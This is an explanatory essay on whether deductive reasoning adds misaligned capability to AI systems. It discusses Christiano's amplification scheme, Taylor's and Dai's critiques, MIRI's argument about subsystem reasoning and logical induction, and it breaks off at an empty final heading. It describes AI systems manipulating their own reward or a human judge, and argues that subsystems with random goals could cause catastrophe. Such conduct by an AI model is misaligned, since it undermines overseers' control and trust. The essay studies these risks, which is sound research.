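# Whether deductive and logical inference is a distinct source of misaligned capability

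## What deduction adds to what a system has learned

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue aims their overseers would accept. Much of it deals with learning. A system's behaviour changes as it trains on data, and researchers try to make sure the new behaviour is acceptable. But a system can also become more capable without new data, by working out what follows from what it already has. A chess program does this when it looks several moves ahead, as does a program that searches for a mathematical proof. A language model also appears to do this when it reasons through a problem step by step before answering. Since the mid-2010s, alignment researchers have disagreed about whether such reasoning can produce dangerous or misaligned behaviour that a method for aligning learning would miss.

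### The terms

*Learning* means changing a system in response to data or feedback. In machine learning, the feedback is usually a score, such as accuracy on labelled examples or reward. The essay *Learning and logic*, about how a machine might pursue goals stated in logic, explains that the learner must be able to observe or compute this score to maximise it.

*Inference* is any computation that draws conclusions from information a system already has. A medical program that guesses a diagnosis from the symptoms on file is doing inference, and its guess can be wrong even if every symptom is recorded correctly. *Deduction* is a stricter kind of inference that derives what follows from given statements or rules, without new data about the world. If the statements are true and each step applies the rules correctly, the conclusion is also true.

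Most interesting deduction involves *proof search*, looking through possible chains of valid steps for one that ends in the desired statement. This is hard because the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. If ten valid steps are available at every point, there are 10²⁰ chains of twenty steps, and nearly all of them are useless.

Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, is a small program that accepts a finished formal proof only if every step follows the rules, regardless of how anyone found it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson now presumes that a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence to the contrary, because the companies back their proofs with Lean certificates, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

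### A worked example

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a problem from a school mathematics contest around 1960. Contestants had five minutes to factor 8051 (write it as a product of smaller whole numbers) without a calculator.

The plain method is trial division, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each following prime until one divides the number exactly. If 8051 has any factors besides 1 and itself, at least one is no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. There are 24 primes in that range, and the first that divides 8051 is 83, the 23rd. Pomerance was sure he could get through them in time, but he suspected there was a cleverer solution. He spent a couple of minutes looking for it and started dividing too late to solve the problem.

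The cleverer solution goes like this. The first square above 8051 is 90² = 8100. The difference is 8100 − 8051 = 49, which is 7². So

8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

The rules of arithmetic already determined these factors, 83 and 97. Pomerance knew how to multiply, how to square a number and how to factor a difference of squares, and no further fact about the world would have helped. Even so, only someone who has found the factors can answer the question, and that person has gained an ability without any new data. Anyone else can then check the answer with a single multiplication.

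Factoring also shows that learning and deduction can work on the same problem. *Learning and logic* considers a program f that outputs 0 or 1, and the task of finding, for a given x, some y such that f(x, y) = 1. In factoring, x could be 8051, y a proposed factor, and f a test of whether y divides x. Because that test is quick to run, a learner could propose factors and collect a reward whenever one passes, which is ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The essay focuses more on programs that are simple to write down but take far too much computation to run, which leaves no score to learn from. People could train a learner on easy cases, where they know the correct answer, and hope that its skill carries over to the hard ones, but they could not tell whether it had.

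### How the cost grows

The trick that factors 8051 works in principle for every odd number that is not prime, since ab equals the square of (a + b)/2 minus the square of (a − b)/2. It is quick only if the two factors are close together. For 2041, which is 13 × 157, someone starting from the first square above it would have to try 40 squares to find one that exceeds 2041 by another square.

In the 1920s the mathematician Maurice Kraitchik found a way to use the failed attempts. Subtracting 2041 from the squares of 46, 47, 49 and 51 gives 75, 168, 360 and 560. None of these is a square, but their product is 50,400². If u is 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 and v is 50,400, then u² − v² is a multiple of 2041. Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the largest number that divides both u − v and 2041, which is 13. Trial division would have been faster for a number this small, but Kraitchik's method is far faster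 for large numbers, and most modern factoring methods build on it.

Pomerance estimates that one of these methods, the quadratic sieve, needs about exp(√(ln n · ln ln n)) steps to factor a number n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Trial division can need about √n steps. Leaving out constant factors, the two formulas give roughly the following.

| Digits in n | Trial division | Quadratic sieve |
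|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10²⁵ steps | 10¹⁰ steps |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ steps | 2 × 10¹⁵ steps |
| 200 | 10¹⁰⁰ steps | 10²³ steps |

So better reasoning about the problem enormously reduces the computation needed, but that computation still grows steeply with the length of the number. A later method, the number field sieve, replaces the square root of ln n in the exponent with a cube root (and adjusts the other terms), which helps more as numbers get longer. Forecasts that assume today's methods can therefore be badly wrong. A 1977 magazine column estimated that factoring one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but in 1994 volunteers using the quadratic sieve did it in about eight months.

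The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on how long a number people can factor. The owner of an RSA key picks two large secret primes and publishes a key built from their product. Factoring the 617-digit numbers in standard keys would take longer than the age of the universe with known methods, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026). Rumours spread in late November 2026 that an AI company had found a fast method, but nobody has confirmed them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that the Anthropic paper some people expected to break RSA was not about RSA.

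The running times for the sieves also rest on the unproved assumption that the intermediate numbers behave as if they were random. In 1992 Pomerance and Hendrik Lenstra proved a bound of the quadratic sieve's form for another algorithm without it. In November 2026 Google published a paper in which Cogentic, its system of AI agents, sets out a proof of a bound of the number field sieve's form, with a constant of 105 in the exponent. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), Google's researchers built the system and gave it an opening instruction, and it produced the proof and a Lean version on its own. Google held the Lean files back for a later release, so nobody outside the company could run the Lean check when the paper came out. The result has no practical use against RSA. Judging by the leading terms alone, the constant is so large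 that the new bound improves on the old one only for numbers of more than about 18 trillion digits.

### Logical omniscience

Standard probability theory does not account for Pomerance's five minutes. It specifies how confident a reasoner should be in each statement, given its confidence in others, so if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A.

Suppose that a reasoner is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Call them A, and let B be the statement that 83 divides 8051. Consistent probabilities have to satisfy

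P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Here A is the axioms of arithmetic and B is a true statement of a number's prime factors. B follows from A, so "A and not B" is a contradiction and has probability 0. P(A) is 1, so P(A and B) is 1, and therefore P(B) is 1. The same argument applies to a 617-digit number, so a reasoner who accepts arithmetic and obeys probability theory is already certain of the prime factors behind every RSA key. Philosophers use the term *logical omniscience* for the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

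No actual reasoner comes close to full logical coherence. *Learning and logic* sketches a training game that illustrates the difficulty. One program assigns probabilities to logical sentences, and a second program earns rewards by finding inconsistencies among them. If the first program could withstand every possible challenge, its probabilities would be fully coherent. In practice, there is always another inconsistency to find and patch. The most one can hope for is consistency on the kinds of question that the second program tends to ask.

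Advanced AI systems are commonly modeled as ideal probabilistic reasoners in arguments about AI safety. Deduction adds nothing to such a reasoner, because it already has every logical consequence of what it knows. A real system may know something for a long time before it deduces a consequence, and the model leaves out this process, which is what the dispute is about.

### Three different claims

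People who worry about deduction, and people who dismiss the worry, can have any of these claims in mind:

1. Deduction adds capability.
2. That capability can be dangerous in someone's hands.
3. Deduction adds aims or errors that aligned learning would not catch.

The claim that deduction adds to a system's capabilities is the easy one to establish. The 8051 problem shows this on a small scale, and denying it seems to require assuming logical omniscience, the idea that a system already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

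RSA illustrates the claim about danger. Anyone who recovers the two secret primes behind a key can read messages meant for its owner and forge the owner's signature. If a system factors a key for a thief, it causes harm even though it has done what its user wanted, has no hidden aim, and has made no mistake. If deduction can give people abilities like this, it is a distinct source of danger, and the remedies are to control who can use the system and for what, or to change the encryption.

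Only the claim about aims and errors would make deduction a distinct source of misalignment. Supporting it would require a system whose training had gone well, so that everything it learned was acceptable, but whose reasoning still led it to pursue something its overseers would reject, or led it through small mistakes to a conclusion they would reject. Nothing in the 8051 problem suggests either, since the search stops at 83 × 97 and has no further goal. But factoring carries little risk of either, because somebody else has set the question and multiplication confirms the answer. A system that reasons about what to do next may have to choose its own intermediate questions, and there may be no quick test of whether it has answered them well.

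Much impressive evidence therefore has almost no bearing on whether deduction adds aims. When an AI system proves a famous conjecture, for example, that is strong evidence only that deduction adds capability.

### Why the question arises, and four answers

The question matters in practice because if developers who ignore alignment can use every technique, an aligned system that lacks one of them falls behind. Jessica Taylor notes in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that ALBA, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 proposal for aligning systems that learn, does not cover search or logic. Christiano's 2019 map of the field, *ai alignment landscape*, also concentrates on learning and leaves out planning and deduction.

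There are four main positions on what to do about that gap.

- Deduction needs its own aligned version. Any technique that makes AI systems powerful should have a counterpart that is about as strong and is also *benign*, Christiano's word for a system that is not optimizing for anything its users would object to. Proof search and planning are no exception.
- Reasoning needs a theory of *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about statements that one's knowledge already settles but that would cost too much to work out. Logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to such statements, are one attempt. Without a theory of this sort, it is hard to say what good reasoning by a limited system would even be.
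- Inference in modern systems is itself learned. A language model picks up its habits of reasoning in training, so whatever aligns the training should reach the reasoning too.
- Checked deduction is safe whoever does it. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem holds, and the motives of whoever found it do not affect that.

Someone could hold two or three of these positions about different kinds of system. They differ on whether inference can produce goals of its own, whether good values survive long chains of reasoning, and whether deduction can supply dangerous abilities that training left out. The first two questions bear directly on misalignment. The third bears mainly on danger, although a developer who kept a dangerous subject out of the training data may be counting on the system's ignorance of it.

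## The case for aligning deduction separately from learning

The view that deduction needs its own aligned version grew out of a strategy for keeping aligned AI competitive. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) starts from the AI system developers would build if they ignored alignment, which he calls the benchmark. Researchers must then find an "aligned analog", a system that is aligned, runs nearly as efficiently as the benchmark, and keeps both properties as the ingredients of AI improve. Christiano calls this a "different problem for each possible AI". An aligned way of learning is enough if the benchmark only learns, but if it also contains a program that searches for proofs, researchers need an aligned version of that program too.

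In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) uses the term *alignment tax* for what is lost by insisting on aligned systems. If the aligned version of a system is much worse than the unaligned benchmark, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence. That would leave a legal and political problem, and Christiano expects its difficulty to depend on how close researchers came to matching the benchmark.

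### How the scheme for learning works

ALBA was an attempt at an aligned version of *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns which actions earn reward without building a model of the world to plan with. In March 2017 Christiano described the strategy behind ALBA in more general terms:

1. Start with a benign overseer, H. At first H is a human expert.
2. Turn H's judgements into a reward function and use it to train an agent, A. The agent is less capable than H but runs much faster.
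3. Let H work with many copies of A. H might get an hour to think about a question and consult A thousands of times in that hour. The combination, written Hᴬ, is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than A does alone.
4. Put Hᴬ in H's place as overseer and train a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A but is more capable. Then repeat.

Suppose H is a personal assistant. One copy of A looks for a time when the whole team can meet, another balances the client's budget, and another chooses lunch. H combines their answers, and A⁺ learns to reach the combined decision directly.

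DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improves in a similar way. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search runs the network many times to find a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then trains to predict the move the search selects. In Christiano's scheme, human-led deliberation replaces the tree search.

Step 3 is a kind of inference, because H and the copies of A reach better answers by thinking longer about the information they already have, without any further training. So a method for aligning learning already relies on reasoning being benign. Christiano says the key challenge of this step is to ensure that the combined system does not acquire new preferences as it becomes more capable. If long reasoning tended to produce new aims, the scheme would fail even for a system that only learns.

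The argument that every agent in the series is benign is inductive. A benign overseer with good training methods produces a benign agent, and a benign agent with a good method of amplification produces a benign overseer for the next round. Christiano had not formalized either half and was unsure whether anyone could do so completely. One difficulty is that small chances of failure can grow exponentially. Suppose A gives a harmful answer once in a billion consultations, and a single harmful answer spoils H's decision. If H consults A 1,000 times per decision, A⁺ goes wrong about once in a million decisions. If the next agent inherits that error rate, amplifying it raises the rate to about one in a thousand, and after another round the system goes wrong most of the time. Amplification would therefore have to keep the error rate down as well as raise capability.

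In practice, developers would probably train one agent continuously and let it help define its own reward. Christiano thought this more realistic but riskier, because the agent could manipulate the reward in a way that rewards more manipulation. H might have to avoid relying on the agent some of the time, or consult an older copy of it.

### What the agent can do and what it costs

Christiano claims that A should be able to perform a task whenever H can perform it and the learning algorithm can learn it. If either condition fails, A does not get the ability.

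The agents could still get far beyond H, because the overseer improves each round. Suppose that the agents stalled at some level below the best that the learning algorithm can reach. If amplification can push past every level short of the maximum, Hᴬ would at some point exceed that level, and the next round of training would keep the gain, so the agents would not have stalled there. The argument also assumes that amplifying a more capable agent never gives a less capable system. Christiano admits that it rests on a leaky notion of "capabilities", since one system can be better at some things and worse at others.

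The overseer is expensive, so the scheme is competitive only if training rarely calls on it. Christiano gives an example of numbers that would be acceptable:

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

The 10% is the extra training that reward learning and robustness require. The 0.01% is how often training calls the overseer, once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, and the 1000 is the compute each call takes, measured in runs of the agent. Training a whole series of agents would take more compute, though perhaps not much more. If each agent takes 20% as long to train as its successor, the earlier ones add 20% + 4% + 0.8% and so on, for a total of 25%.

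Christiano hoped the method would achieve these things but did not measure any of them. He thought there was a chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that the basic strategy could eventually produce benign, state-of-the-art model-free reinforcement learners. In the longer term, he hoped the overhead would shrink towards zero as the underlying algorithms got stronger.

### Where deduction drops out

The scheme covers only the components of a system that developers train end to end, meaning that feedback on the final output shapes everything in between. A hand-written proof search isn't trained this way, so an overseer has no training to take over. Christiano recommended using the scheme for every component that relies on model-free reinforcement learning, and meanwhile developing an aligned variant of each other technique that plays a role in AI systems. Researchers can't write a sum like the one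 above for a technique until they have an aligned variant of it.

Christiano named planning as the likely obstacle, in particular reinforcement learning that plans extensively with a model of the world. Planning could cause trouble even if learning has gone well. Suppose a system has learned to score plans correctly except for one bad plan in every million, which it gives the top score. This scoring is accurate by any ordinary standard, and someone who compares ten plans will almost never encounter a bad one. But a planner that searches ten million plans will encounter about ten, and it will choose one of them because they have the best scores.

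This seems to be the best reason to think that something other than learning can add misalignment. But it applies to planning, which uses an imperfect measure of what people want. A proof search looks for a chain of valid steps, and if its rules are sound, it accepts only valid chains. Someone who wants a separate aligned version of deduction therefore needs another argument.

### Taylor's criticism

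Christiano presents the missing techniques as further work. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Taylor suggests a more basic problem: learning does not explain enough of what makes an agent capable. ALBA can reproduce the part of a system's success that comes from feedback. This is enough for recognising objects, where there is feedback on whether the answer was right, but not for philosophy. Although people can grade philosophical arguments, they need some way of thinking about the question to do so, and the grades do not explain how they acquired it.

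Taylor compares learning to the work of an investor, who looks for signs that a project will succeed. An entrepreneur has to reason about the project itself to run it. A system that has only learned to spot good projects might not know how to carry one out.

Taylor then lists three kinds of system that people could have good reason to think powerful, without being able to explain that power as learning:

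- A system organised very much like a human brain. Its builders might expect it to behave like a brain even though they had not worked out how much of the brain's intelligence is learning.
- A system that natural selection produces inside one large simulated world, if nobody can split that world into smaller ones without losing efficiency.
- A system built on a better understanding of reasoning, which reasons according to rules that its designers worked out.

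ALBA could not produce an equivalent of any of these, in Taylor's view, because it has no learning process to copy.

The example of evolution seems to conflict with Christiano's statement that the scheme applies to techniques like evolution. The difference is probably in how selection works. If a developer breeds thousands of candidate programs and scores each one separately, an overseer can supply the scores. But when creatures compete in a single large world, each one's survival depends on everything else that lives there, so there is no separate score for an overseer to replace. Taylor recalls Christiano suggesting that such a process might turn out to combine selection and deliberation, which could be enough to build an aligned version.

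A system built on understood rules of reasoning is the closest to deduction. Suppose a company discovers how to build a reasoner from scratch, much as engineers build a calculator, and the reasoner works out excellent strategies without training. An ALBA developer could watch it succeed but could imitate only its outputs. If the company cares little about alignment, it pulls ahead of the ALBA developer.

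How much this matters depends on whether good actors must keep up with badly motivated ones. Taylor reads Christiano's strategy as copying whatever methods badly motivated actors use to gain influence, but using that influence for good ends. On this reading, a method that good actors cannot copy is a serious gap in the strategy. But Taylor also thinks that powerful actors can coordinate, and that altruists should be better at it than others. If they can agree not to use a technique, they do not need an aligned version of it. Christiano replied that an actor who stands to gain from open competition would stay out of such an agreement unless the others offered very generous terms or used force. Still, Christiano does not treat coordination as hopeless, and describes alignment as a first line of defence or a complement to regulation.

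Taylor also objected, in line with the point about step 3, that analysing amplification requires a model of how humans with limited computing power reason, and that no existing model was good enough. Human reasoning over time is deliberation, whereas ALBA aligns systems that learn, so the scheme depends on a kind of reasoner that it does not explain how to align. Christiano was more optimistic, and expected that an argument could rest on plausible, well-supported empirical assumptions without a full theory of limited reasoners. Christiano also agreed that learning is not the only driver of AI, but considered it the hard part.

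The philosophy example is convincing for philosophy, but it transfers poorly to formal proof, because a proof checker gives perfect feedback on any finished proof. A learner can therefore train directly on proof search, with the checker's result as its reward. However, it gets this reward only for proofs it finds, so on a hard theorem it may search for a very long time without any reward.

### The exchange with Wei Dai

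Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and philosophy, asked in the comments on Taylor's post why learning itself had to be aligned. Dai suggested that it might only need to be well understood and well behaved, so that designers could use it safely inside a larger system that also contained search and logic. Christiano answered that learning should be benign whether it made up the entire AI or only part of it. Christiano thought an AI made entirely out of learning was the single most likely design, though not a particularly likely one. If developers instead combined learning with other useful techniques, Christiano hoped to have "safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient".

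The planning example shows why the word "composable" is important. The learned scores are good enough for a person comparing ten plans, and the search is an ordinary program with no aims, but combining them results in a bad plan.

Christiano thought that extending ALBA to search and planning would be straightforward. The main obstacle was *security amplification*, which means combining many copies of an agent that some inputs can trick into a larger system that is harder to trick. ALBA needs this anyway. Planning could still be the likely sticking point, because a planner searches through exactly the kind of unusual input that causes these failures. It could be easy to say where the planner goes and still very hard to make the result safe. Dai could not see the straightforward extension and asked for a post explaining it, adding that Taylor had apparently not seen it either.

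Christiano was less definite about logic. He found it harder to say what a useful technique would look like, other than "run your agent ...", which a developer can also do with ALBA.

Dai also asked how this related to the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was studying the theory of ideal reasoning. If Christiano covered learning and MIRI covered logic, their work would be complementary. Christiano replied that MIRI's work was more of a substitute, because MIRI seemed to expect learning to end in disaster and was looking for a way around it. Dai took this to mean that Christiano did not expect the other ingredients to be very hard to add once learning was aligned. If Dai was right, Christiano himself saw a weaker case for a separate aligned version of deduction than his call for an aligned variant of every technique might suggest.

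### Whether running the agent for longer is enough

Deduction needs no separate technique if letting an aligned agent think for longer gives all the same benefits. In principle it does, at least for formal proofs. A proof-search program is a list of simple instructions, so H could hand each one to a copy of A, write down the result and go on to the next. With enough time and paper, H would find every proof that the program finds.

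But the scheme is meant to be competitive in how much computation it uses. Take a problem with ten valid steps at every point, and suppose that each consultation with A tries one chain of steps. A thousand consultations cover every chain of three steps. A prover that tries a billion chains covers every chain of nine. To match it in this way, H would need a billion consultations instead of the 1000 in Christiano's calculation, and 0.01% of a billion is 100,000. The overseer would then use 100,000 times as much computation as the agent, where Christiano had hoped for a tenth as much.

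The gap is much smaller if A has a good sense of which steps to try. If A can narrow ten possible steps down to two at each point and always keeps the right one, there are only 512 chains of nine steps, and a thousand consultations are plenty. Some evidence suggests that systems can learn this kind of judgement. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018) describes a prover with practically no hand-written hints about mathematics, which learned where to search from its own earlier attempts. On problems it had not seen, it solved over 40% more than a baseline prover within the same number of inferences.

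The experiment compared two provers, so it doesn't show how an overseer with assistants would do. It also held the number of inferences fixed, but not the total computation, which includes the learned guidance. And a rival can use the same guidance. The trained system already combined learned judgement, which chose the steps, with ordinary code, which carried them out. Christiano's scheme could cover the judgement, but it would be wasteful to have a language model or a person carry out the steps.

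Another possibility is to train A⁺ to give the results of a long search immediately. This works only if the learning algorithm can find a pattern in the results. Nobody knows a pattern in the digits of large numbers that reveals their prime factors. If an overseer factored a thousand such numbers and trained A⁺ on the answers, A⁺ would probably still have to search to factor the next one. Here the second condition of the capability claim fails, and the gain from one round does not carry over to the next.

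An amplified overseer is most likely to miss deductions that a dedicated prover would find when they are long and mechanical, in areas where nobody has a good sense of which steps are promising. The obvious remedy is to let H run the prover as a tool, which anyone who thinks checked deduction is safe will accept. But the system then contains a component that the learning scheme did not produce, which is the situation Christiano's call for composable ingredients was meant to address.

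Other deductions are hard to reach because they do not divide easily into pieces. Kraitchik's way of factoring 2041 is an example. Suppose H gives each candidate square to a different copy of A, which subtracts 2041 and checks whether the difference is also a square. The four copies whose differences Kraitchik would multiply together each correctly report that theirs is not. The product of those four differences is a square, which is the fact H needs, but no copy has seen all four. H will find it only by asking a question that nobody had a reason to ask before Kraitchik. Once people know the method, the work divides very well, as the volunteers who factored the 129-digit number showed.

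A commenter on Taylor's post raises a general version of this worry about *meta-execution*, Christiano's preferred form of amplification at the time, which breaks a task into small pieces of thinking. When people follow an argument, their minds change in ways that are hard or impossible to put into words. If each helper works for only ten minutes, or even a day, and starts with only what the last one wrote down, those changes are lost. The group may then fail to reach conclusions that one person would have reached by thinking for a month. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano includes the possibility that amplification can't handle important parts of cognition among the obstacles that might make the whole approach unworkable.

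A conventional prover would probably not have come up with Kraitchik's idea either. The loss here is relative to a reasoner, human or artificial, that keeps a whole problem in mind for a long time. This somewhat supports Taylor's claim that agents reason as well as learn, but it does not suggest that proof search is the ingredient that needs an aligned version.

### What an aligned version of deduction could be

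Christiano sketched one possible ingredient, and *Learning and logic* sets a standard for it. Whatever a learner can do with logic to earn rewards, a logical reasoner should be able to do when logic is the goal. For instance, if a learner can argue persuasively for a theorem to win a reward, the reasoner should assign that theorem a high probability. Christiano doubted that hand-coded provers would keep up, because their rules fix how they represent a problem, often poorly. Given some facts about the order of X, Y and Z, for example, it is better to place them on a line than to list every inequality. He thought there would at best be a race between logical algorithms and other AI systems.

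The proposal was the training game from the previous section, in which one program assigns probabilities to sentences and another earns rewards by finding inconsistencies. The challenger can make four kinds of check:

- The probability of a sentence must equal the probability that it is true together with some other sentence, plus the probability that it is true without it.
- Adding one instance to a general statement must not change its probability.
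- Obviously equivalent sentences must have the same probability.
- Observed facts must have probability 1.

The four checks can catch failures of mathematical induction, even though none of them mentions it. Suppose the first program assigns a high probability to a property holding for 0, and to the rule that if it holds for one number it holds for the next, but a low probability to it holding for 1,000,000. The challenger can ask for the probability at 500,000, move to whichever half contains the larger drop, and keep halving. After about 20 questions, it reaches two neighbouring numbers with different probabilities, which contradicts the rule the first program accepted.

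However, Christiano had no principled way to make the challenger look for inconsistencies relevant to the question, and wrote that the whole scheme would be useless without a solution. He considered rewarding challenges that are correlated with the question, training another program to judge relevance, and favouring simple sentences.

The four checks may also be too narrow, since people often reason from statistical patterns that no logical rule captures. A human judge could assess a wider range of supposed inconsistencies, but a powerful challenger would then have an incentive to manipulate or deceive the judge. Purely symbolic reasoning might have avoided this danger. The risk of misalignment enters this design through the reward from a human judge, not through the logic.

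By 2019 Christiano was treating learning, planning and deduction as separate targets for alignment. In the talk accompanying *ai alignment landscape*, his breakdown of the field, he suggested that alignment failures in deduction might be a little more subtle than the others, but he did not describe them in detail. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that this breakdown might fit powerful deductive algorithms less well, depending on how they became powerful.

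It is hard to see how deduction itself could be misaligned. Valid deduction yields only what the axioms and rules already imply, so anyone who dislikes the results must object to the axioms or the rules. Shah accepts this but thinks it leaves plenty to worry about. A system that perfectly maximises its reward can likewise go wrong only if the reward is wrong, and that is the standard argument for AI risk. Shah expects a system that only turns mathematical axioms into theorems to be harmless, because it takes no high-impact actions, but being harmless would not make it aligned.

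A hospital might give a scheduling system the rule that a schedule is acceptable if no admitted patient waits more than four hours. The system could validly deduce that it is acceptable to turn most patients away at the door. If hospital staff wrote the rule by hand, no method for aligning learning would have caught the mistake. If the system had learned the rule from examples, the mistake would be a failure of learning, which an aligned learning method should have prevented. Whether deduction needs its own aligned version therefore depends a good deal on where its premises come from.

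## The case for a theory of logical uncertainty

Taylor's objection that nobody had a good model of reasoning with limited computing power reflects a view that was common at MIRI, where Taylor then worked. Researchers there worried less about a system's premises than about whether its designers would understand how it reasons. They thought that if the designers did not, powerful reasoning would still appear, but in parts of the system that nobody could follow.

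### Reasoning that the designers do not understand

Taylor later spelled out the argument using two terms. *Top-level reasoning* is reasoning that a system's designers understand, for instance because it follows a well-known algorithm. *Subsystem reasoning* is reasoning that the top level produces and whose algorithm the designers do not, by default, understand.

AlphaGo's designers wrote its top level, which consists of the tree search, the self-play and the training procedure, and they know how each of these works. The network that suggests moves came out of training. It may in some sense predict what a move leads to, but nobody wrote the method it uses to do so. Taylor thought the top level explained most of AlphaGo's strength. That would not be true of a program that breeds game-playing programs by keeping and recombining the high scorers. Its top level contains almost nothing about games,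 and with enough computing power nearly all the skill would be in the programs it had bred.

The argument is about *consequentialist reasoning*, which means choosing actions by working out what they would lead to. It has five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts (acts that decisively change the course of the world) will reason well about consequences.
2. By default, AI development will not produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
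3. So these systems will do their good reasoning in subsystems.
4. Such a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not fit human interests.
5. So by default, the first systems capable of pivotal acts will have misaligned goals and cause a catastrophe.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose conversation with Taylor led to this formulation, was most sceptical of the opening claim. The first systems that can do something so consequential might reason well only in certain domains, just as AlphaGo works out only the consequences of moves on a Go board. Such systems could still be dangerous, since some domains are broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great harm, but if systems are limited in this way, the scope of their domains deserves attention. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical, and thought the claim depended on how much of a competitive edge general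 reasoning about consequences gives.

Cotton-Barratt had mixed feelings about the random goal. If developers keep a subsystem because it does a task well, that selection should push its goal towards the task. Taylor replied, with some uncertainty, that selection probably constrains the goal very little, because systems with different final goals tend to pursue similar intermediate ones.

Nate Soares of MIRI did not think developers had to understand good reasoning to build a powerful system. Soares would have been less worried if they did, presumably because they would then have to gain that understanding first. Soares hoped that people who understood good reasoning could build systems in which that reasoning is visible. Another commenter also expected subsystems to outperform the top level, but thought they would be collections of hacks with no simple description. If that is right, a theory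 of ideal reasoning may not help anyone understand them.

Working out such a theory and building AI on it was one of several responses Taylor listed. Developers could also keep AI systems as limited tools and leave the reasoning about consequences to people, hope that well-understood algorithms stay dominant, or try to align a system that does its reasoning in a subsystem. Taylor put Christiano's programme in the last group. The grantmaker Daniel Dewey suggested that systems could learn to reason from humans. Taylor also pointed out that tree search already handles part of the problem by estimating the value of positions it cannot fully work out, and the lack of a formal theory had caused no trouble there.

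### From blueprints to bets

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, illustrates logical uncertainty with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball put into the box comes out of one of two chutes, but even someone with the full blueprint may not know which, because the machine is too complicated to trace. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a very capable system would do almost all its reasoning under this kind of uncertainty, since it would often have to predict what a plan or a piece of software will do.

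The case for a theory of logical uncertainty rests on an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the whole tree of possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers know from Shannon's description what a practical chess program approximates, and can see why its shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for reasoning in general.

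The problem is much older than research on AI safety. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) trace it at least to 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good recognised that fully coherent probabilities require logical omniscience. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities on logical sentences. In 1967 Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and Ian Hacking proposed weaker standards that a limited reasoner could meet. Soares and Fallenstein, citing a 2004 paper by Gaifman, say that almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty. In a further paper in 2015, they asked what would make such reasoning trustworthy.

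Hacking's proposal leads most directly to logical induction. A standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if a person's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer them a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss by knowing a logical fact that the other person does not. At the school contest, Pomerance might have accepted an even bet that 83 does not divide 8051. Anyone who had done the division would have been certain to win, although Pomerance's only failing was that he had not yet reached 83. Hacking wanted a test that did not demand omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues ultimately find his methods unsatisfactory but describe their own as similar in spirit.

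### How logical induction works

Their idea is to limit the bookmaker. A reasoner passes the test if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from it at limited risk. The definition needs four ingredients:

- A *deductive process* slowly puts out theorems. By day n, for example, it might have put out every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A *market* gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%.
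- A *trader* is a program that looks at the prices so far and orders shares to buy or sell. It may run for longer each day, but its running time on day n must stay below some polynomial in n, such as n³.
- A *plausible world* is any way of marking all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has put out so far.

Write Tᵢ for a trader's orders on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and W( ) for what a set of holdings is worth in world W. The trader *exploits* the market if the values

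W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W that is still plausible on day n,

have a lower limit but no upper limit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as unbounded profit with finite risk tolerance. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process outputs the theorem, the trader loses everything it has spent in some plausible worlds, which is at most about $50 if the theorem appears on day 100. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

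Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process then shows that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms never settle which one is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this framework the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and contrasts it with a market that pays out only on proofs. There, a sentence that the axioms cannot settle would be worthless, and so would its negation, whereas in a logical inductor the two prices approach a total of $1.

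### How the market sets its prices

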